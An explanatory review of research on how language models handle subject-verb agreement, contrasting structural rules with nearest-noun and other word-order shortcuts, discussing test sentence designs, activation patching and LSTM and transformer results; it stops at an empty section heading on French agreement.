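# Structural rules and nearest-noun shortcuts in how language models handle syntax

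## Subject-verb agreement and the two kinds of rule

In English, a present-tense verb changes form to match its subject, as in "the key is here" and "the keys are here". Linguists call this subject-verb agreement, and they call the property the two words share (singular or plural) grammatical number. Researchers have long used agreement to test what a language model, a program that predicts text word by word, has learned about syntax.

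A common test sentence is "The key to the cabinets is here". The verb has to be "is" because there is only one key. The rule that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject gives the right answer. This rule is structural (many papers say "hierarchical") because it depends on the phrases of the sentence. A much simpler rule is that the verb takes the number of the last noun before it. This nearest-noun rule, which some papers call AGREE-RECENT, is linear because it depends only on word order. It wrongly gives "are". If the sentence has "cabinet" instead of "cabinets", both rules give "is", so a model that completes it correctly could be following either one.

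Another shortcut is the first-noun rule, under which the verb agrees in number with the first noun in the sentence. For "The key to the cabinets", this rule and the structural rule both give "is". They give different verbs only in sentences like "The cabinet's keys are here", where the first noun, "cabinet", is not the head of the subject.

Shortcuts like these do well on ordinary text. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, reports that 95% of the subject-verb pairs in a Wikipedia corpus have no noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, and only 0.25% have three or more. A model that used only the nearest-noun rule would therefore get nearly all of these verbs right, so high accuracy on randomly chosen sentences is weak evidence that a model uses a better rule.

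### Phrases, heads and attractors

A phrase is a group of words that behaves as a unit. "The key to the cabinets" is a noun phrase, and "key" is its head noun, the noun that determines whether the whole phrase is singular or plural. "To the cabinets" is a prepositional phrase, a preposition followed by a noun phrase. A relative clause modifies a noun, as "that the parents love" modifies "farmer" in "The farmer that the parents love swims".

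An attractor is a noun other than the subject's head that the verb could wrongly agree with, such as "cabinets" in the first sentence and "parents" in the second. Many authors use the word only for nouns that differ in number from the head, since only those can cause an error, and some write "distractor" instead.

Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues (2015), in *Structures, Not Strings*, give two short rules that build phrases of the "key to the cabinets" kind. A noun phrase consists of a determiner (such as "the") and a noun, and a prepositional phrase may follow. A prepositional phrase consists of a preposition and a noun phrase. Applied to the test sentence, they give this tree:

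- Sentence
  - Noun phrase, the subject: "the key to the cabinets"
    - Determiner: "the"
    - Noun: "key" (the head)
    - Prepositional phrase: "to the cabinets"
      - Preposition: "to"
      - Noun phrase: "the cabinets"
  - Verb phrase: "is here"

The structural rule amounts to a path through this tree, from the sentence down to the subject noun phrase and then to the noun directly under it. "Cabinets" is also a noun, but the path doesn't reach it because it is inside a smaller phrase within the subject.

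Because each of the two phrase rules refers to the other, the subject can grow without limit, as in "the key to the cabinets in the offices on the upper floors". The path to "key" stays the same while the number of words between "key" and the verb increases. No model that predicts from a fixed number of preceding words can handle every such sentence.

### Why linguists care about the difference

Linguists use the term structure dependence for the claim that the rules of grammar refer to phrases rather than to positions in a string of words. The classic illustration is the English yes-no question. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" when the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "will", "does" or "is") moves to the front. The rule must specify which auxiliary moves when a sentence has more than one.

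Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, goes through candidate word-order rules for forming yes-no questions, following an argument that dates back at least to Noam Chomsky in 1971. In "The dog will bark" the third word moves to the front, but in "The dog in the corner will bark" the sixth word does, so a rule that counts words from the start fails. Moving the first "will" works for both sentences but turns "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" into "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?" Moving the last "will" fixes that case but fails on "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark". Moving the auxiliary of the main clause works every time.

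Hunter makes the same point about agreement, where the noun that controls the verb is the first of two nouns in some sentences and the second in others, so counting words or nouns can't identify it. According to Hunter, natural languages are full of patterns like this, which depend on phrases and can't be described by counting, while the reverse is unheard of.

The claim also applies beyond verbs. Everaert and colleagues point to "anybody", which needs a negative word such as "not". "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is grammatical, but "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody" is ungrammatical. "Not" comes before "anybody" in both sentences, but in the second it is inside the relative clause.

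The standard experiment on how networks generalize also uses the question rule. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) compare a structural rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary. Both rules turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?", so training examples like this are ambiguous data. The rules give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle." The structural rule yields "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the linear rule yields "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Held-out sentences of this second kind make up a disambiguating test. A network shows hierarchical generalization if it trains only on ambiguous data and then follows the structural rule on the disambiguating test.

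Chomsky used the same example to argue that children must have an innate bias toward structural rules, since they all learn the right rule even though they seldom hear sentences that would distinguish it from the other. McCoy and colleagues note that researchers have long disputed both the premise and the mechanism. One can ask which rule a trained network follows without settling that dispute.

### What happens inside the model

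Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To test agreement, researchers feed in "The key to the cabinets" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". The usual measure is the difference of their logarithms:

log p(is) − log p(are)

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.05, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4. The difference is positive when the singular verb is more likely and negative when the plural is. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the normalizing term cancels in the subtraction, so the difference in log probability equals the difference between the two logits.

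Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, average this difference over many sentences and call it the agreement gap. For accuracy, they count an item as correct only if the model gets the verb right for both a singular and a plural version of the subject. Very early in training, the models they studied favored the singular verb whatever the subject was, so the models would have had perfect accuracy on a test with only singular subjects.

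Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream.

A layer consists of a set of attention heads (unrelated to head nouns), which move information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Each unit of the MLP, called an MLP neuron, adds a fixed pattern to the token's vector, with a strength that depends on what the vector already contains.

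The model predicts the next word from the vector of the last token. After "The key to the cabinets", that token is "cabinets". A model that follows the nearest-noun rule can therefore get the grammatical number from that token's own vector. A model that predicts "is" because "key" is singular has to bring that information from three words back, and only attention heads can do that.

For token *i*, the output of an attention head is

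Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector of token *j* and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token *i* gives to token *j*. The shares add up to 1. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe where they come from: the head computes a "query" vector for the receiving token and a "key" vector for each possible source, and a close match between the two gives a large share. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from a source once it has a share. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations, where a head reads from and what it copies, are completely separable. A good deal turns on this in the case of agreement.

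### Finding a component and finding its rule

Researchers looking for the parts of a model that matter for agreement start with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. In purely behavioural tests, the pair is usually a grammatical and an ungrammatical version of the same sentence. In work on a model's internals, it is more often two prompts with different right answers, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

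Activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, uses such a pair. Researchers run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations, the numbers that its components produce. They then run it on "The key to the cabinet", but replace one component's activation with the saved one. If the model's preference shifts from "is" toward "are", that component carries information that affects the choice of verb.

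Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers replace an activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), and check whether the behaviour breaks. Yao and colleagues treat a large shift under patching as a sign that a component is sufficient to control the verb, and a collapse of the agreement gap under mean ablation as a sign that it is necessary.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one component reads another's output. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a circuit in this sense need not be the smallest set of components that could produce the behaviour.

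Patching on "The key(s) to the cabinet" may identify an attention head that flips the verb between singular and plural, but this doesn't show which rule the attention head computes. In every pair of this form, the noun that changes is the subject's head noun, the first noun, and the second word. A component that copies the number of the first noun would therefore produce the same result as one that finds the subject's head noun.

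A more fundamental problem than the shortage of test sentences is that patching detects only components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the components that deal with the person, but not the ones that make the answer a country.

In the agreement pair, what stays the same is the structure. The word "to" and the order of the phrases are identical in both prompts, and so is everything else that marks the first noun as the head. If the attention shares are also roughly the same in both runs, the change in a head's output at the last token is approximately

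A(key) · W_O W_V (x_keys − x_key)

where A(key) is the share that goes to the subject noun. Patching measures this product. It can show that A(key) is well above zero, but not why, and the "why" is where a structural rule and a first-noun rule differ. Mean ablation has much the same blind spot when the average comes from sentences built on one template, because the average preserves whatever those sentences have in common.

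Researchers who use these methods often acknowledge the gap. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads to find the ones that matter for agreement across 29 languages. They then studied separately which words those heads attend to, because patching had shown which heads are important but not how they behave. Even that second step cannot distinguish between the rules, because their prompts ask for the conjugation of a verb and end with a single subject pronoun just before the verb form, with no competing subject. The same problem arises outside grammar. In the arithmetic experiments of *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), the overlap between circuits showed whether two problem formats engage the same units, but not what those units compute.

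Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and found that only 19% used interventions. They judge that insight into the detailed mechanisms is still limited.

Whether a model follows the structural rule involves three separate questions. The output question is which verb the model picks, which researchers can test by comparing probabilities on sentences where the rules disagree. (People also make mistakes on such sentences, so an occasional error does not prove that the structural rule is absent.) The route question is which token the information about number comes from and which components carry it to the point of prediction. Patching is well suited to answering this. The selection question is how the model settles on one noun as the source of that information. The structural rule and its linear alternatives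 are competing answers to the selection question, which can remain open even when the other two have convincing answers.

The literature has not always kept route and selection apart. Yao and colleagues write that a minimal agreement circuit must recognize and store the number of the subject, carry it to the point of prediction, and license the right verb form. This list assumes that the model has already selected the subject. They present the circuit they find as one route for the number, not as the complete mechanism. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) had already included selection, listing the model's tasks as detecting number, storing it over time, and identifying which nouns go with which verbs.

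Solinsky and Pakhomov's results show where selection would have to happen. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's vectors down into simpler features, on a small model called Pythia-70M. The features they report include ones they label "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". If the labels are right, "plural noun" should be active on "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets" and "plural matrix subject" should not, so selection would be whatever the model does to get from the first feature to the second.

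## Sentence designs that separate the rules

A sentence separates two rules only if they make different predictions for it. After "The guard near the doctors", the structural rule predicts a singular verb and the nearest-noun rule predicts a plural one, but after "The guard near the doctor", both predict a singular verb.

An agreement test has two possible answers, so one sentence can only sort the candidate rules into two groups. A correct answer is evidence against the rules that give the wrong verb but leaves the others as candidates. A thousand more sentences with the same structure and the same mix of singular and plural nouns add very little, since each rule gives the same answer on all of them. Sentences of different kinds help far more, because *n* kinds allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of answers.

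### The rival shortcuts

Five shortcuts are worth checking in any agreement test. Two are the nearest-noun and first-noun rules, and the other three are:

- **Majority number:** use the number that most of the nouns so far have.
- **Fixed distance:** use the number of the word a fixed number of places before the verb. Four places is right for "The key to the cabinets is".
- **Skip nouns after a preposition:** ignore every noun that follows a preposition, and use the last noun that remains.

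The last of these is the hardest to tell from the structural rule, since most test sentences put the attractor in a prepositional phrase. Other shortcuts don't involve choosing a noun. A model can always pick the more common verb form, or rely on word associations, such as "dog" with "barks".

Shortcuts can score surprisingly well outside English too. In *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) tested several on a French construction in which a past participle agrees with an object that comes before it, as in "Les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" ("the offers that the directors have accepted"). On about 68,000 sentences from books, matching the last noun's number (singular or plural) gave the right answer 88.6% of the time. Using the majority number was right 70.0% of the time, matching the first noun 69.5%, and matching the last word of any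 kind with a number marking 60.3%. Always choosing the singular would have scored 65%. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, scored 80.8%, less than the last-noun rule. Transformers scored 93.5%.

Li and colleagues then sorted the sentences by how many of the four shortcuts gave the right answer. On the 3,149 sentences where all four failed, transformers were right 74.1% of the time and LSTMs 34.9%. This is good evidence that the transformers were using something better than those four shortcuts, but they may have been using a fifth. For example, in "Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("the number of offers that the director has accepted"), the participle is plural and all four shortcuts give the singular. A rule that makes the participle agree with the noun just before "que" gives the correct plural. Li and colleagues mention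 that they could have added this rule to their list.

### Which shortcuts survive which sentences

The table below gives each rule's prediction for the next verb. The fixed-distance rule uses the noun four words back, and a dash means there is no noun in that position. Wrong predictions are in bold.

| Words before the verb | Correct | Nearest noun | First noun | Majority | Fixed distance | Skip after preposition |
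|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard | singular | singular | singular | singular | – | singular |
| The guard near the doctors | singular | **plural** | singular | tie | singular | singular |
| The guard near the doctors by the car | singular | singular | singular | singular | **plural** | singular |
| Beside the cars the guard near the doctors | singular | **plural** | **plural** | **plural** | singular | singular |
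| The guard that the doctors near the car | plural | **singular** | **singular** | **singular** | plural | plural |
| The guard that the doctors liked | singular | **plural** | singular | tie | – | **plural** |

The usual attractor sentence, in the second row, rules out only the nearest-noun rule. Adding "Beside the cars" at the front rules out three shortcuts, because the first noun, the nearest noun and most of the nouns are plural while the subject is singular. Hobbs and McCoy (2026) built the test in *Collocational bootstrapping* from sentences like this, such as "By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades". Every test item has a prepositional phrase on either side of the subject, so a model that ignored nouns after prepositions would get a perfect score.

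In the fifth row, the next verb is "like", which belongs to the relative clause and agrees with "doctors". The correct noun is now neither the first nor the last. A variant of the preposition rule that takes the first remaining noun instead of the last would wrongly pick "guard". The fixed-distance rule picks the correct noun only because "doctors" happens to be four words back.

Only the sixth row excludes the preposition rule, because its attractor, "doctors", is the subject of a relative clause and doesn't follow a preposition. The sentence uses the past tense "liked" because "like" would put a plural-marked word immediately before the verb being tested.

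No single row excludes all five shortcuts, but together the rows do. It is still easy to invent a word-order rule that passes every row, such as "take the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition, but if 'that' has occurred with no verb since, start looking after 'that'". Dropping "that" defeats this rule, because in "The guard the doctors near the car like" it picks "guard" instead of "doctors" for the inner verb. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson et al., 2021) tests relative clauses both with and without "that". No finite set of sentences can exclude every word-order rule, but a good set leaves only rules too long and specific to be plausible.

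Tests of inner verbs need a separate control, because nested sentences are difficult for reasons unrelated to choosing the wrong rule. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) used Italian sentences equivalent to "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", with all eight combinations of singular and plural for the three nouns. Their control sentences begin "The son says that the girl next to the fathers", and up to the inner verb they differ only by the added word "says". The nouns come in the same order, so the nearest-noun, first-noun and majority rules give the same answer in both versions. If a network does worse on the nested version, the nesting must be the cause. Lakretz and colleagues expected an LSTM to fail on the inner verb because it had very few units for carrying number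 over a distance, and its accuracy did fall below chance. Human readers also made more errors there but stayed above chance.

A model's failure on an inner verb may also reflect how researchers presented the test. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses earlier experiments in which transformers, given sentences without any prompt, did much worse once a three-word prepositional phrase separated the inner subject from its verb. When prompted, a large model outperformed people on almost all of the nested structures.

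### Crossing the subject with the attractor

The standard design for sentences with one attractor uses all four combinations of number: "the guard near the doctor", "the guard near the doctors", "the guards near the doctor" and "the guards near the doctors". The reason for using all four is easiest to see with a simple model of the difference in log probability, d = log p(singular verb) − log p(plural verb). Let S be +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and let A be the same for the attractor. Then, roughly,

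d = b + s·S + a·A

Here b is a bias toward one verb form, s is the influence of the subject and a is the influence of the attractor. A model that follows the structural rule has a = 0, and one that follows the nearest-noun rule has s = 0. With all four combinations, researchers can estimate b, s and a separately and check whether the subject and attractor interact.

Suppose that b = 0, s = 2 and a = 1. The attractor then has half as much influence as the subject, but the four values of d are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the model still chooses the right verb every time. A model can therefore have perfect accuracy while relying substantially on a shortcut.

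The bias term explains a common asymmetry. The model gets "the guard near the doctors" wrong when a > s + b, and "the guards near the doctor" wrong when a > s − b. A bias toward plural verbs (negative b) makes the first error more likely and the second less likely. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues found this pattern in an English LSTM in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). The LSTM was right 87.2% of the time with a singular subject and plural attractor, and 92.0% of the time with a plural subject and singular attractor. They suggest frequency as the cause, since English plural verbs look the same as infinitives and several other forms. Finlayson and colleagues likewise found that GPT-2 favored the correct verb more strongly for plural subjects in every structure they tested.

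The direction of the bias depends on the verb and the language. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found that early in training, models preferred "is" to "are" but plural forms like "admire" to singular forms like "admires", which in each case is the more frequent form. In French, the singular participle is the unmarked form, and the transformers that Li and colleagues tested were right on 98.9% of singular participles but only 83.5% of plural ones.

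Researchers sometimes focus on plural attractors because these cause more errors in people. Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, found attraction effects only with plural attractors. But an experiment with only singular subjects and plural attractors would measure b + s − a, so researchers could not tell whether the attractor influenced the model or the model had a general bias toward plural verbs.

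Averaging over the four combinations loses the same information. The nearest-noun rule averages 50%, because it is right on the two combinations where the nouns match in number and wrong on the other two. A model that always chooses the singular verb also averages 50%. Michaelov and Arnett followed the combinations separately through training and found rapid changes that the average hid. After an early phase in which the models always preferred "is", accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with plural attractors and fell sharply for singular subjects with plural attractors. Both changes would be expected if the models had begun to match the verb to the preceding word.

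Yao and colleagues count a pair of sentences as correct only if the verb is right for both versions of the subject. Under this scoring, the nearest-noun rule gets 0% instead of 50%. The attractor stays the same within each pair, so the rule gives the same verb twice and is wrong once. The first-noun rule still scores 100%, since the subject comes first.

### Controls and their costs

An attractor also puts more words between the subject and the verb, so errors might come from the distance alone. Lakretz and colleagues (2019) compared "The boy near the car greets" with "The boy openly and deliberately greets", which has the same number of intervening words but no second noun. The LSTM was right about 99% of the time with the adverbs, well above its scores with mismatched attractors, so the errors came from the second noun rather than the distance.

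However, Finlayson and colleagues found that putting adverbs before the verb increased the effect of the subject's number in GPT-2. They suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which raises the probability of the correct form more than that of the incorrect one. Comparing attractors with adverbs may therefore make attractors look more harmful than they are.

An adverb can also go after the attractor, as in "The boys near the car kindly greet". This separates the nearest-noun rule from an even simpler rule that uses only the word before the verb. The nearest-noun rule still gives the wrong verb form, but the word before the verb is now an adverb, which has no number. The LSTM did better on these sentences than on those without the adverb, reaching 91.2% and 99.2% on the two mismatched combinations.

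Zacharopoulos and colleagues moved the attractor while keeping sentence length the same. They compared "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs" with "The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs", and with a baseline that has no second noun, "The writer who walks fast but rather clumsily climbs". The last noun before "climbs" is "journalists" in both attractor versions, so the nearest-noun rule predicts the same errors in both. But GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, was near chance when the attractor was next to the verb and showed no significant effect when it was further away. This fits sensitivity to the preceding word better than a strict nearest-noun rule. The experiment had only five sentences for each combination of conditions, and the researchers caution that word meanings may have affected the results.

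Sentences with two attractors let researchers test which one causes more agreement errors. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018) describes earlier work with phrases like "the threat to the presidents of the company", in which the noun closer to the subject led people to make more errors than the noun closer to the verb. Its own experiment with 144 participants found much the same for nouns inside a relative clause. Human-like errors in a model are therefore not evidence that it follows the nearest-noun rule.

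Excluding the first-noun rule requires phrases before the subject, but they make the sentences less natural. Hobbs and McCoy acknowledge that their artificial data probably has too many such phrases. Without a comma, "Beside the cars the guard" can also be the start of "Beside the cars the guard likes", where "the guard likes" is a relative clause modifying "cars". The correct verb agrees with "guard" on either reading, but a model trained on ordinary text might do badly just because the sentence is unusual.

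A model may also choose the right verb because it has learned that guards wait and cars don't, and nonsense words remove that cue. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) used 2,800 sentence pairs with zero to three attractors, then replaced the subject nouns with the invented words "wug" and "wugs", so a model can't have learned which verbs go with them. But the subject is still the first noun in every sentence, so the first-noun rule gives the right answer for every pair, however many attractors it has.

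Li and colleagues also tried a nonsense version of their French test, using grammatical but meaningless sentences. Transformer accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 92.6%, so word associations explain little of the original score. A "mirror" version, in which they switched singular and plural throughout each example, lowered transformer accuracy to 81.3%. They say they have no clear explanation for the size of this drop.

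They also shuffled the words before the participle. Shuffling leaves the majority number unchanged, so it shows roughly how well a model can do by counting alone. Transformers were still right on 88.0% of the easiest sentences after shuffling. On the sentences where all four shortcuts fail, their accuracy dropped from 74.1% to 32.6%, so their success on these had depended on word order.

Hobbs and McCoy used a milder control than nonsense words. For each verb, they kept ten nouns from appearing as its subject in training, then used those nouns in the test, so the test contained familiar words in new pairings. This method requires control over the training data, so it can't be used on most existing models.

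### Which pairs reveal which components

The same considerations apply to the pairs of prompts that researchers use for activation patching, except that only what differs between the two prompts can have an effect. In a behavioural test, an attractor of the wrong number can expose a shortcut by causing an error.

In the pair "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", only the subject changes. A component that just copies the number of the attractor has the same activation in both runs, because the attractor is "doctors" in both. Replacing one activation with the other changes nothing, so the component appears irrelevant to agreement. Yet it may be pushing the model toward a plural verb in both runs, which is wrong when the subject is "guard". In the formula above, swapping the subject changes d by 2s, and b and a cancel.

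LSTMs are known to have a pathway like this. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues found two units that carried the subject's number across the attractor, and a set of "short-range" units that encoded the number of the last noun. After "The boy near the cars", the short-range units encode a plural, and changing "boy" to "boys" would not affect their state at the verb.

Finlayson and colleagues' results for GPT-2 illustrate the cancellation. Their main measure, the total effect, compares the odds of the two verb forms before and after the subject's number is swapped. The logarithm of 1 plus the total effect equals d for the singular subject minus d for the plural subject, so if the attractor shifts both values of d by the same amount, the shift cancels out. They found that the number of an attractor in a prepositional phrase made no significant difference to the total effect. But when they looked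 at singular and plural subjects separately, the preference for the correct verb was stronger if the attractor matched the subject's number, an influence that the total effect had missed.

Balancing the attractors across the set of pairs, as Yao and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem and can even hide the attractor pathway from mean ablation. If a component contributes a·A to d, replacing it with its average removes that contribution. The preference for the correct verb then falls by a when the attractor matches the subject and rises by a when it doesn't. These changes cancel out in a balanced set, at least if the rest of the model responds roughly linearly. Reporting results for matched and mismatched sentences separately would reveal the effect.

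The direct way to find the pathway is to swap only the attractor, for example between "The guard near the doctor" and "The guard near the doctors". The correct verb is "is" in both, so we measure a shift in the log probabilities rather than a change of answer. Gidi and colleagues do something similar in languages where the two subjects take the same verb form. Under the structural rule, the swap should not affect the choice between "is" and "are". Any component that produces a shift is carrying the attractor's number to the prediction.

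The component may be one that researchers have already found by swapping the subject. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) traced the influence of both nouns and found that the attractor's number followed the same main path as the subject's, but more weakly. The attractor helped agreement when the two nouns matched in number and interfered when they didn't. Researchers who swapped only the subject would have found this path, but it would have looked as if it carried only the subject's number.

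Each swap can show that a noun's number reaches the last token. But because both prompts in each pair have the same structure, neither swap can show why the model relies more on one noun than on the other.

To study selection, researchers need pairs that differ in structure but keep the nouns' numbers the same. For example, "The guard near the doctors" and "Near the guard the doctors" contain the same five words, with a singular noun first and a plural noun last, but the first takes "is" and the second takes "are". The nearest-noun rule predicts a plural verb for both, and the first-noun rule a singular one. If a model gets both right, something inside it other than the nouns' numbers must differ between the two, either how it divides attention between the nouns or a marking of the subject in the nouns' own vectors. Patching can then locate the difference.

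The preposition-skipping rule also gets this pair right, but it fails on the pair "The guard that the doctors knew" and "The guard knew that the doctors". These again share all their words but need different verbs next. Because "doctors" follows no preposition in either, the rule picks a plural verb for both, which is wrong for the first. A shortcut that uses the nearest noun unless a verb follows it would get both right. But this shortcut fails on "The guard near the doctors", so the two pairs work better together than alone.

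The drawback of such pairs is that words change position. "Guard" is the second word of "The guard near the doctors" and the third word of "Near the guard the doctors", so researchers can't simply copy activations position by position. The last word is the same in both. In the pair with "knew", even the last word differs, so a patch there replaces a verb's activation with a noun's.

### Counterfactual inputs and the definition of the task

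The prompt that supplies the replacement activations is often called the counterfactual or corrupted input. Patching leaves unchanged whatever the two inputs share. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, see this as an advantage because it lets researchers study a specific task while ignoring general grammatical processing, but it is a drawback for questions about grammar itself. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

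The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods for locating the parts of a model that perform a task, uses this idea in its design. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB* that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". In their example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right recipient over a random name, rather than just producing the right recipient.

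Heimersheim and Nanda describe several ways to alter the same kind of sentence. Replacing the names while keeping the grammatical structure shows where the model represents the names. Changing who gives and who receives, while keeping the opening names in place, also changes which position belongs to the recipient. Swapping "guard" for "guards" is like the first change, and turning "The guard near the doctors" into "Near the guard the doctors" is closer to the second. They recommend small changes to find components, but to confirm what those components do, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle.

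Because results depend heavily on the choice of counterfactual, Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual for every example in MIB. Some counterfactuals change the right answer and others don't. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) kept these pairings in a competition based on the benchmark, which they describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Fixed pairings make the scores of different methods comparable, but each score still applies to one particular contrast. None of the benchmark's tasks, which include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities, tests syntactic agreement.

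An agreement task in MIB's format would have the same limitation as its sentence pairs. MIB measures a circuit's faithfulness by giving every component outside the circuit its activation from the counterfactual input and checking how much of the model's preference remains. If the counterfactual changed only the subject, a component that copied the attractor's number would have the same activation whether or not the circuit included it, so leaving it out would not lower the circuit's faithfulness score.

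Using several kinds of pair would avoid this, but it may also produce several circuits for agreement, and these need not be different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for a simple copying task, found with sets of inputs that differed in how common their words were. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on one another's inputs, and a smaller experiment on agreement gave the same result. Researchers would have to test a circuit found with subject swaps and one found with attractor swaps on each other's pairs to learn whether they compute different things.

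## Which verb models choose when the rules disagree

Researchers were testing subject-verb agreement in neural networks before transformers existed. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM on a tenth of these to predict, from the words before the verb, whether the verb was singular or plural. The LSTM was wrong on only 0.83% of the remaining sentences.

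That figure looks less impressive next to the results of their baseline networks. These networks saw only the nouns of each sentence, in order, without verbs, prepositions or any other clue to structure, and were still wrong on only 4% to 5% of the verbs.

When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject, the nearest-noun rule would have been wrong every time. The full network was wrong 6.5% of the time with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, while the nouns-only networks were wrong 40% to 46% of the time. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, and the nouns-only error rate reached 84%.

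The full network's errors also depended on words other than nouns. With one attractor and no relative clause, its error rate was 3.2%. The rate rose to 9.9% with a relative clause that began with a word like "that", and to 25% with a relative clause that had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". A rule based on noun order can't explain these differences, because the nouns come in the same order in all three cases. But a model that fully represented the structure wouldn't make so many more errors when "that" is missing.

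Linzen and colleagues had trained this LSTM specifically to predict verb number. Their language model, trained only to predict the next word, was wrong on 6.78% of verbs overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about a billion parameters was wrong 28.5% of the time when the sentence had a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction doesn't teach a network this kind of agreement.

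Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned this conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTM language models with more careful tuning and tested one on the same Wikipedia sentences. It did far better than the Google model and nearly as well as the network trained directly on verb number.

For their main experiment, they took sentences in four languages with at least three words between the two agreeing words, and replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentences are nonsense, so word meanings no longer help with the choice between "finds" and "find". For comparison, they trained an LSTM with access to only five words at a time. The table gives accuracy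 in percent.

| Language | Full LSTM, original | Full LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, original | Five-word LSTM, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 70.2 | 58.2 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 90.9 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 91.5 | 85.7 |

The full LSTM lost some accuracy on nonsense sentences but stayed well above chance, so it wasn't relying only on which nouns go with which verbs. Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense, only slightly better than the model. But the five-word LSTM came within about three points of the full model on Hebrew and Russian nonsense, so most of those sentences don't require a long memory. The English results come from only 41 original sentences. Nonsense words also don't rule out the first-noun rule, which solves part of this test,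 as Li and colleagues point out.

### Why average accuracy says little

In Wikipedia text, about 95% of subject-verb pairs have no attractor, so the average accuracy of the nearest-noun rule and the structural rule differs by only about five points. A model could fail on every sentence with three or more attractors and still lose only a quarter of a point.

General measures of a language model's quality are even less informative, because verb number is a small part of predicting text. Linzen describes a 2018 comparison in which an attention-only network predicted the average word better than a recurrent network but made three times as many agreement errors on sentences with four attractors.

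A model can also pass tests that look syntactic by using simple statistics. Linzen's example is the choice between "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" A model that predicts each word from only the previous one gives the correct question a higher probability, because "who is" is much more common than "who crying".

### French agreement when the shortcuts fail

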